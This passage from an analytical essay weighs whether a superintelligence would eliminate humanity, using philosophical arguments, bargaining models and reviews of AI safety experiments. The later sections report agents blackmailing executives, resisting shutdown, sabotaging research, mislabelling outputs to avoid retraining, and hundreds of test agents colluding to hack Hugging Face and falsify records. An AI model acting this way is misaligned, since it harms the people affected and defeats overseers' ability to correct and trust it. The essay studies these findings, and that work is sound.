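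In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Functions that get those 992 sums right and nearly all the others wrong vastly outnumber functions that can add. By the same reasoning, the network should memorize its examples and fail on everything else, yet such networks do learn to add sums they have never seen. On another task, Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks do exist by deliberately building some that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoided such networks and reached 98.5 percent accuracy.

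Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities. That rule fails for a falling die, which could in principle come to rest at any angle but almost never stands on a corner. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Belrose and Pope report that Carlsmith replied that he puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be lots of ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope respond that there also seemed to be lots of ways for a network to memorize its examples.

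Evan Hubinger and other commenters on the essay argue that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same simple function, so a count of settings favours addition, as it should. This answers the objection to counting, but the result now depends on which goals are simple for a network to represent, and nobody knows whether concern for people is one of them.

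A stronger reply is that training penalizes a network that can't add, but a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever it wants, so training can't correct its goal in the same way. The commenter who makes this point concedes that it applies only to systems that are able to scheme. When designers can stage the situation that matters, a little variety in training can be enough to correct a wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to run to the right-hand edge of a video game level, where the coin always was, instead of learning to fetch the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. Developers can't use the same method to stop a machine from seizing the world, because they can't give it real chances to do so during training.

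Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible bad goals is not evidence by itself. Their 0.1 percent estimate doesn't follow from that, since a bad argument for a conclusion isn't evidence that the conclusion is false. They give other reasons, but only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could win. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* faults Yudkowsky and Soares on similar grounds, objecting that they rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. The analogy shows that training can produce goals nobody intended, but not how often that will happen or how far the goals will stray.

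### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the argument uses "intelligence" ambiguously. To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth pursuing. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. If the two premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

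A defender of the argument can use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. To escape control, a machine must be very good at planning in every field, including persuasion, engineering and strategy. It may also be able to think about goals. But it has to judge any change to its own goal by some standard, and its present goal may be the only standard it has. A machine built to calculate pi could write an excellent essay on why its goal is pointless and still continue calculating.

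So the argument isn't invalid, but Müller and Cannon do rule out a common way of making it, which treats the machine as a narrow optimizer when defending orthogonality and as an all-round genius when explaining how it wins. Thorstad describes a related fault, the "wise fool problem", in which the machine is modeled as wise enough to overpower humanity yet too simple to understand the reasons against doing so.

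### Knowing what is right

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some of them expect a superintelligence to discover these truths as it would discover new physics, and so learn that it mustn't exterminate people. Even present systems give sensible answers to many moral questions. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave the usual moral reasons. This is some evidence against stories in which a machine does something monstrous because it misunderstood an order.

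But a machine can recognize a reason without acting on it. An anthropologist can explain what a taboo forbids and predict who will be outraged when somebody breaks it, without feeling bound by it. Philosophers called externalists think moral judgement works the same way, and that it motivates only people who also want to do what is right. Internalists, by contrast, think anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. If they are right, a machine with no such motive doesn't make moral judgements. It could still understand morality as the anthropologist understands the taboo, though, and what we call that understanding wouldn't change what the machine did. Even a real motive may be weak, as it is in people who think they should give more to charity and don't.

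Even a machine that acted on the moral truth might eliminate us. If morality requires maximizing happiness, the machine might replace people with minds that are happier and need fewer resources.

A realist who expects safety therefore needs to show that moral truths exist, that the machine will find them, that they will motivate it strongly enough, and that they protect people. Thorstad points out that moral motivation can be imperfect, as his own is, without leading anyone to disempower humanity. Those who expect catastrophe therefore also have to show that the machine's moral motivation would be bad enough to allow that.

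### A machine with no lasting goal

The machine might not have any lasting goal. Gallow mentions, before setting the doubt aside, that plenty of technology does useful work without wanting anything, and clever technology might be no different. Belrose and Pope go further, arguing that a "goal" is just a convenient summary of behaviour and that training produces a bundle of habits set off by different situations.

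They describe a hospital planning system that generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. If the system can search through vastly more plans, it finds ones that exploit flaws in the rating program, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. It doesn't start to blackmail patients, even though it would be natural to say that it wants to avoid lawsuits.

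*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues against the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue a goal it has. That seems right about what rationality requires, but a machine that ranks possible futures by its present goal will still give a low rank to a future in which it has lost that goal, as Gallow's calculation suggests. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that either of two leading accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, will support his frightening conclusions.

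The best reply to all this is that customers pay for long projects, and a system that reliably finishes them behaves as if it had a goal for at least that long, whatever is going on inside it. How steadily present systems pursue goals has to be measured. But a goal can last for months and still be modest, and a machine that builds a bridge and then stops has no obvious reason to take over the world. The argument requires a goal that is both lasting and open-ended, which the demand for finished projects doesn't by itself produce. A powerful machine without lasting goals could still kill a great many people, but it would do so by accident rather than by choice.

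### From power to killing

Even a machine that seeks complete control may not seek to kill anyone. Carlsmith's argument for existential risk, as Thorstad sets it out, runs from the construction of powerful AI to the disempowerment of humanity, which it counts as the catastrophe whether or not anyone dies. Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that seeks power for itself must take it from others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, compare AIs with states. A state that seeks power doesn't usually wipe out every competitor, perhaps partly because it cares at least modestly about the people in rival states.

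A machine that kills to pre-empt resistance has a reason to do so only while people are dangerous. If it already has near-absolute power, it has little to fear from them. If it has a slender lead, it has much to fear, but may not be able to kill everyone and would risk a great deal by trying. Gallow notes that extermination might leave more to chance than the alternatives, because people's response is hard to predict. The motive is strongest in between, when the machine could win but couldn't be sure of staying in control. People who survived might build a second superintelligence, and to prevent that it would have to watch them for ever. Killing them would be a way to avoid the trouble. (People might also have something to offer in trade, which would give it a reason to hold back.)

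Taken literally, Yudkowsky's line about atoms overstates the resource motive. Eight billion people at about 50 kilograms each amount to less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. The planet they live on would be far more useful to the machine. Even that would be a small gain for a machine that could use the sun's whole output, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. Early on, however, when the machine had only the Earth to work with, leaving room for people could deprive it of a large share of its resources and slow it down.

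If keeping people alive eventually takes so few of a machine's resources, a very slight concern for them might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a public exchange with Soares in 2023. He said human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources, which for the whole world is about 100 dollars a year, on minor aims such as preserving a habitat or avoiding killing people they barely care about. Soares doubted that a machine's stray concerns would be for people as they are and what they want, rather than for some distorted substitute. In 2024 Yudkowsky compared the Earth's share of the sun's light to 77 dollars of the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who wouldn't necessarily give that sum to anyone who asked, even though he wouldn't miss it.

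Yudkowsky's comparison shows that a machine would need some motive to spare us, even if doing so took few of its resources. It doesn't answer Christiano's argument, which assumes that the machine has a slight motive. They disagree about whether training would produce such a motive, and whether it would be concern for actual people. A system that learns from human writing could well acquire some of that concern, but it could also learn to value contented faces, or a small sample of humans kept in a reserve.

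Slight concern for people also protects them only when the machine gives up little by sparing them. A trillionth of its concern wouldn't stop it from killing billions during a takeover if they stood in its way. That concern might save the survivors afterwards, leaving humanity disempowered but not extinct.

### Which inferences hold

It does follow that intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee our safety. It also follows that a machine with a lasting, open-ended goal would usually have reason to take near-absolute power if it could get it cheaply. These two results are enough for the claim that a superintelligence *might* choose to eliminate humanity. To conclude that it probably *would*, one needs at least three further premises:

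- Training will give the machine a lasting, open-ended goal, and nothing else it cares about will outweigh the gain from taking power.
- The machine will have no concern for people, or too little to pay what sparing them costs at the time.
- People will be dangerous enough, or their habitat useful enough, to make killing them worthwhile.

These premises concern what particular training methods produce and what situation the machine is in, so neither the orthogonality thesis nor any theorem about random goals establishes them. This is why Gallow ends his paper by calling for "careful empirical work" on the desires that future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

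## Would such a machine gain more by fighting humans or by dealing with them?

Even a machine with a strong motive to take power might prefer not to fight for it, because fighting is destructive and can fail. Most human conflicts stop short of war for the same reason. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this observation to develop what is now the standard bargaining model of war. He assumed that both sides are rational and asked why they would ever fight.

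Suppose the machine and humanity are dividing something worth 1, such as all the world's resources. If they fight, the machine wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. The war costs the machine *c* and humans *h*, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to the machine and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans, so both prefer any split that gives the machine a share between

*p* − *c* and *p* + *h*

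The width of this range is *c* + *h*. As long as war causes any losses, some deal is better for both sides than fighting. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* stresses that this holds whatever the odds of winning and the exact size of the losses.

If the machine has a 60 percent chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the world's resources by fighting, the machine's share in a peaceful deal can range from 50 to 70 percent, which leaves humans 30 to 50 percent. If the machine's chance is 99 percent and each side would lose only 1 percent, its share ranges from 98 to 100 percent, and humans keep at most 2 percent. A peaceful deal still exists, but people might not be able to live on it. If humanity needed 5 percent of the world's resources to survive, a machine that cared only about its own share would rather fight than leave them that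 much.

Peace would also require people to make concessions. They now control almost everything, and a machine with a 60 percent chance of winning a war would gain by fighting unless they gave it at least half of what they have.

The machine would leave humans at most 1 − *p* + *c*, its chance of losing plus the damage it would suffer from the war. Even humans who are almost sure to lose can therefore bargain if they can make victory damaging for the machine. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), uses a version of the model in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources and the winner takes the rest. If war would destroy 20 percent, a machine with a 99 percent chance of winning expects about 79 percent from fighting, so it would leave humans up to 21 percent to avoid it.

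### How a bargain can fail

The two sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. Suppose each would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting, and the machine puts its chance of winning at 80% while humans put it at 40%. The machine will then accept no less than 70% of the stakes, and humans will concede no more than 50%. They can't settle the disagreement just by sharing their estimates, because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Offering proof can also weaken the side that offers it. If a machine proves it can shut down a power grid by naming the flaw it would use, for example, engineers will fix the flaw.

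Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into odds in a war, nobody has fought a war of this kind, and leaders who think of AI systems as docile tools may assume their side would win. But he concedes that the two sides might not disagree even if the war is hard to forecast, since both might be uncertain in the same way.

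A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know the odds exactly. It arises when a deal would benefit both sides now, but one will later have the power and a reason to break it. Suppose humans and the machine divide resources worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. The machine's chance of winning is 30 percent in the first period and 95 percent in the second. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins.

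If humans fight now, they expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3. If they wait, the most the machine will leave them in the second period is 0.15. Even if it lets them have everything in the first period, they get only 1.15, so attacking now is better for them. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans everything now and 0.35 later, because the machine would then get 0.65 instead of the 0.5 it expects from an early war. But once the machine is strong, it can expect 0.85 from fighting, so humans have no reason to believe it will settle for 0.65.

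A machine that foresees that attack has a reason to strike first or hide how fast it is growing. But if it can grow undisturbed, it gains by staying peaceful until it is stronger.

Goldstein expects a severe commitment problem because AI capabilities improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may learn to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave no time to adjust a deal in small steps. Neither side can easily compromise when the deal itself would shift the balance of power, since accepting an off-switch would make the machine weaker and being allowed to improve itself would make it stronger. He suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, but a cap strict enough to work would probably also prevent superintelligence, so it would avoid the problem rather than provide a way to bargain with such a machine.

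He also models how far a war would go. If both sides limit the fighting, each gets 0.4. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1, and if only one does, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limiting the fighting is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies often manage this by observing obvious limits that apply to both, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no civilians whom people could spare in return, and their data centres might stand in the middle of human cities. Whether a war stays limited matters for human survival, because a limited war could leave people alive but with less power.

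Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war but doesn't estimate it. He also limits his analysis to systems with roughly human-level power because, he says, strategic models don't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills. A superintelligence might remove much of the disagreement about who would win. But it would make the commitment problem worse, and it might make *c* so small that people had almost nothing to bargain with.

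### Giving the machine something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether law could change these incentives. They consider "moderate-power" systems, which are strong enough that people can't reliably control them but would still run a risk by fighting. They model three sets of legal rules. In the table, the machine's payoff comes first and the humans' payoff second.

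| Legal rules | Both attack | Only the machine attacks | Only humans attack or exploit | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rights for AI | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |
| Protection from the worst treatment | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |
| Rights to trade | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 | 0, 5000 | over 5000 each |

Under present law an AI system is property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner will want to replace it, and the state will back the owner. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining the system as an attack, since either would defeat its goal. In their model, if the AI has no rights, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1000 instead of the 3000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening the machine with punishment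 won't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would change this only if the payoffs were favourable. In the second row of the table, people exploit the machine and it obeys, because 1500 is better than the 1000 it would get by fighting. If a one-sided attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, the machine would still need more than 1000 to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3000 they would get by leaving it alone. Such a right also transfers value from people to the machine, so the machine has reason to doubt that people will respect the right for long.

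Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract not to exterminate humanity would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which people supply computing power in return for a vaccine. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful partner. War remains possible even then, because a side that expects an attack should still attack.

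This result depends on how much the machine values trades in the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose the machine thinks each trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last. Its expected total from trade is then 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3000, and no number of further trades can raise it to 5000. The payoffs are only illustrative, so the exact threshold has no significance, but a rising power has reason to expect trade to end.

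The model also caps the value of victory at 5000 but lets the value of trade grow forever. A machine that won a war could keep producing wealth without people. It would therefore have to compare what people add to its output with what it could produce using the resources they consume.

### What people could sell

People might still have something to sell even if the machine did every job better. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on them. The accountant is slower but gives up less by doing the job, which economists call a comparative advantage. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find them.

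But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. The machine would never pay a person more for a job than it would spend doing the job itself. Suppose a robot can do a person's daily work on the servers with 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity and a little computing time. The person's food alone contains about 3 kilowatt-hours of energy, and growing it takes more. Unless the computing time is very valuable to the machine, the most it would pay is too little to keep the person alive. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the price of their feed.

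Salib and Goldstein accept that a machine whose scarcest resource is energy would do best to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". But they argue that the scarcest resource may instead be computer chips, which people don't need to live. The machine could then trade generously with people, giving them things it can easily spare. A more capable machine might also solve its energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and be short only of chips.

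This reply is convincing as long as the machine can't quickly make more chips. Given time, it could make more by turning farmland into factories and power stations, which would leave people short of things they need.

The machine might also replace human labour altogether. Salib and Goldstein answer that human hands may remain better at some delicate tasks, that training data for some jobs may be hard to get, and that a more capable machine gives up more valuable work whenever it does a menial job itself. But the machine could leave menial work to simple robots that run on cheap chips, and people would then have to compete with those robots. Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails if people lose even their comparative advantage. Trade in land and materials wouldn't save it, since that would last only until the machine had bought what it wanted.

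They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, for example, have less religious conflict today. But this evidence may not apply to a superintelligent machine, which, unlike either community, might be able to replace its trading partners with robots.

### Would rights make the machine stronger?

A machine that can own property could get rich and spend the money on computing power, weapons or political influence. Granting machines property rights to prevent a war could therefore speed up the shift in power that makes war likely.

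Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter only for systems of moderate power. Weak systems stay under control with or without rights, and if the first system to be considered for rights can already overpower humanity without losing much, "We are dead either way." They don't assume every superintelligence would be that strong. For the systems in between, their model predicts war if people grant no rights, so granting them can't make war more likely and at worst delays it.

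Salib and Goldstein admit that delaying war by giving a machine rights could backfire. A moderate-power system might use its rights to grow until it no longer feared or needed people, and then win a war that people could have won earlier. Suppose people have an even chance in an early war and no chance in a late one. If an early war is otherwise certain, rights reduce the risk of defeat only if the machine has less than a 50 percent chance of outgrowing its need for peace. If an early war is not certain, that chance must be lower still. The early war is certain because of the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose, and they acknowledge that others are possible.

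Salib and Goldstein's main remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could bar AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would also deny them any right to reproduction or privacy. A system with property has something to lose, so courts could punish it with fines or bans on trading.

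People could also build up their own defences, so that the machine would still lose a lot by going to war. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to the machine if it took over. In the bargaining model, such a system raises *c*, and so raises the share the machine would leave to people, but only if the machine can't disable it first. Fines and bans likewise deter the machine only while it is too weak to ignore the courts.

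## What do experiments and incidents with today's AI systems show?

Theory alone can't settle whether training would give a machine a lasting, open-ended goal and too little concern for people, but researchers can look for signs of both in existing systems. The strongest evidence for the fear would be a system that pursued the same aim in unrelated situations, resisted shutdown after being clearly told to allow it, and hurt people when that served its aim. This behavior would count for more if the system had no reason to suspect a test, since a system that misbehaves only in obvious tests may be playing a role.

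Most of the evidence comes from language models working as agents, which can take actions such as sending email or running code. Many write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers read this text for clues about motive, though it may not reflect what produces the behaviour.

### Blackmail and a locked server room

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, an agent called Alex handles a firm's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down and replace it. Anthropic reported that models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar conduct in at least some cases. The leading models blackmailed the executive in about 80 to 96 percent of runs.

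In the lethal scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen will kill him. An automatic alert would summon help, but the agent can cancel it, and most of the models were willing to. This result is the closest to the extermination people fear, but it involves one simulated man who is an obstacle to the agent, and the agent can let him die with a single command.

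Anthropic called the lethal scenario extremely contrived and said it had seen no such conduct in real use. In the blackmail scenario, the agent faces a threat and learns a damaging secret at the same time, and it has few ways to respond other than blackmail. Direct orders not to endanger people or exploit their private lives made the harm less common but didn't stop it.

The models sometimes wrote that they suspected a test. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's leading model, blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. This was not a controlled comparison, because the runs may have differed in other ways, but it does not support the idea that the model misbehaved because it recognized a test.

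### Later models

*Blackmail at 8 billion parameters*, a 2026 replication on seven smaller models, found blackmail rates from 0 to 28 percent. Larger models, meaning those with more weights, generally blackmailed more. But Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, did so about nine times as often as a Llama model with 70 billion. Adding three lines that told the agent to use all available information, including personal information, raised Gemma's rate from 28 to 61 percent and another model's from 18 to 68 percent. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, a summary of the same work, attributes the differences between models to safety training. Some models discussed coercion in their reasoning and then decided against it.

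Anthropic has trained its own models to stop blackmailing people in the test, and its *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. It also reports that training on prompts very similar to the test cut the blackmail rate without improving the model's results on a separate assessment of its conduct. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, worked better in unfamiliar situations.

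Lynch, Hughes and colleagues say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, likewise record substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But they also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of a test. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognizing the test, unless the intervention disturbed the model in some other way.

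Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of failure in models from six companies. They wrote fictional workplaces, had an auditing program play the human colleagues, and ran each main scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, an AI laboratory is about to remove features linked to introspection from a model. The tested model plays the agent running the experiment, which has objected but been overruled by its managers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed its interference in 11 of them. Together, the other eleven models covertly sabotaged the work once in 220 runs. Several often intervened openly, for example by putting the job on hold without permission and telling the team.

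In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to alter records that would expose a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Criminals could exploit such obedience, but it isn't evidence that a machine has hostile aims of its own.

The researchers also asked Claude models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's orders. That AI had refused, on moral grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the false label "compliant" in 74 percent of calls. When they told it that developers would use the "compliant" label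 for this purpose instead, it gave the false label in 3 percent.

Of these results, this one looks most like a system protecting a value from change, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the value was opposition to surveillance and to the mistreatment of AIs. A model that deceives its supervisors for a good cause is still hard to control, but its motive is quite different from indifference to people. The behaviour also depended on wording. After the researchers defined "compliant" more strictly, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92 percent of calls.

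These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they didn't find that model's weak point. The samples are also small, so a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of around 16 percent.

### Switching a system off

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the system down. According to BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, several leading models sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. OpenAI's o3 did so frequently, sometimes even after a warning to comply.

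Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* they describe what happened when they varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| Instructions | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; the shutdown message comes as a surprise | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice and an order to allow shutdown | 84% |
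| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

For the first figure, the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early, so Gemini didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the clearest instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

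Palisade clarified its instructions and found that some resistance remained. The Google DeepMind team also tested Palisade's clarified instructions, which worked less well than the team's own. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million similar situations.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it often treated the message as part of a puzzle. This possibility appeared in its reasoning in a third of the failures with the original instructions, and in 89 percent of the fewer failures that remained after an advance warning. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers compared the set-up to an escape room, where a player told that picking up the key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending it.

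A critic in the same discussion replied that the model's behavior still fit instrumental convergence. It couldn't finish the problems after shutdown, so it had a reason to avoid shutdown, and a firmer order merely outweighed that reason. Developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. A member of the team answered that he was much less worried about a goal the model takes from its instructions, which the developer can override by adding a rule, than about one it carries from one situation to the next.

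The experiment supports both positions. The models drew a reason to stay on from their assigned task, and clear instructions overrode that reason. The experiment provides little evidence that the models value survival for its own sake.

Another participant pointed out that unclear instructions can't fully explain this behavior. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail test, the agent had no explicit goal, and the fictional company's messages said that the new model would keep the same priorities as the agent it replaced. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others expressed doubt about the description of the new model. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests or from suspicion of the set-up.

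### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of why the agents did it.

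Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The test's designers hadn't intended it, but this was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the targets, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

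The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 were trying to help the other agents. An agent could have several motives, but understanding the scoring was the main one for about 60.

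The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got those answers, and they hoped to find a way around that check. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way to cheat.

Many of the agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one declined to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered this manipulative. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

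Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. One wrote that a sacrifice was rational, since its own prospects were already poor. This does not fit well with a strong drive to survive. But machines that sacrifice themselves for one another could be harder to stop than machines that look after only themselves. The agents also put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their actions to fool the automatic scoring, though METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people.

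The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The same model ran about 5 percent of the agents involved, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading. Nobody checked the count of motives in detail. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances.

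*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A comment published with the essay explains that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful for that. METR's evidence fits this explanation well. Trying hard to finish the task was enough to lead hundreds of agents to take part in a crime against a company unrelated to their assignment.

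Lynch and colleagues describe a smaller incident that took place outside any test. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a human volunteer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. These two incidents weaken the objection that harmful conduct appears only in scenarios researchers invent. The Hugging Face agents knew they were taking a test, but they also knew that Hugging Face was outside it.

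### Errors that serve no goal

A machine that pursues a goal its makers didn't intend should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of current models are. If a model answers the same question thirty times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If its answers scatter, part of the error is variance. In their notation,

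error = bias² + variance

and the incoherence of a model's errors is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means that all its errors are systematic, and a score of 1 means that they are all inconsistent.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

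Larger models didn't consistently make more coherent errors. Among the Qwen3 models, errors on easy questions became more coherent with size, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a mathematical optimum. As the networks grew, they improved faster at identifying the optimum than at moving towards it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

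These findings are evidence against the idea that more intelligence automatically makes a machine more single-minded. But incoherence is measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.20 to 0.08. Its incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 percent, although its total error falls to a fifth of what it was and its behaviour becomes less erratic.

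The tasks also had clear right answers, and the study doesn't measure hidden or open-ended goals. Hägele and colleagues say their tests involved no serious mismatch between what developers wanted and what developers rewarded. They worry that such a mismatch, where it exists, would come to account for most of the error as models improve.

Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. This is harder when a system acts in the world, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone or averaged with others. But agents might also reduce variance by checking each other's plans. The Hugging Face agents developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, and kept up a shared effort for days even though they often misunderstood their situation and sometimes quarrelled.

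### Playing a part

Language models learn partly from fiction, which contains many machines that fight to survive. An agent that reads about its own replacement and an executive's affair may simply continue the story in the expected way. Several results fit this explanation. Gemini treated the shutdown as a puzzle, a few permissive lines greatly increased blackmail in small models, and Anthropic improved its models' behaviour partly by training them on stories about admirable AIs.

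Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested increased its blackmail. That should not have happened if models misbehave because they know they are performing for researchers, so that explanation fails. A model might still take on a role without recognizing a test, just as it picks up the tone of a letter, and current experiments can't easily distinguish this from a motive of its own.

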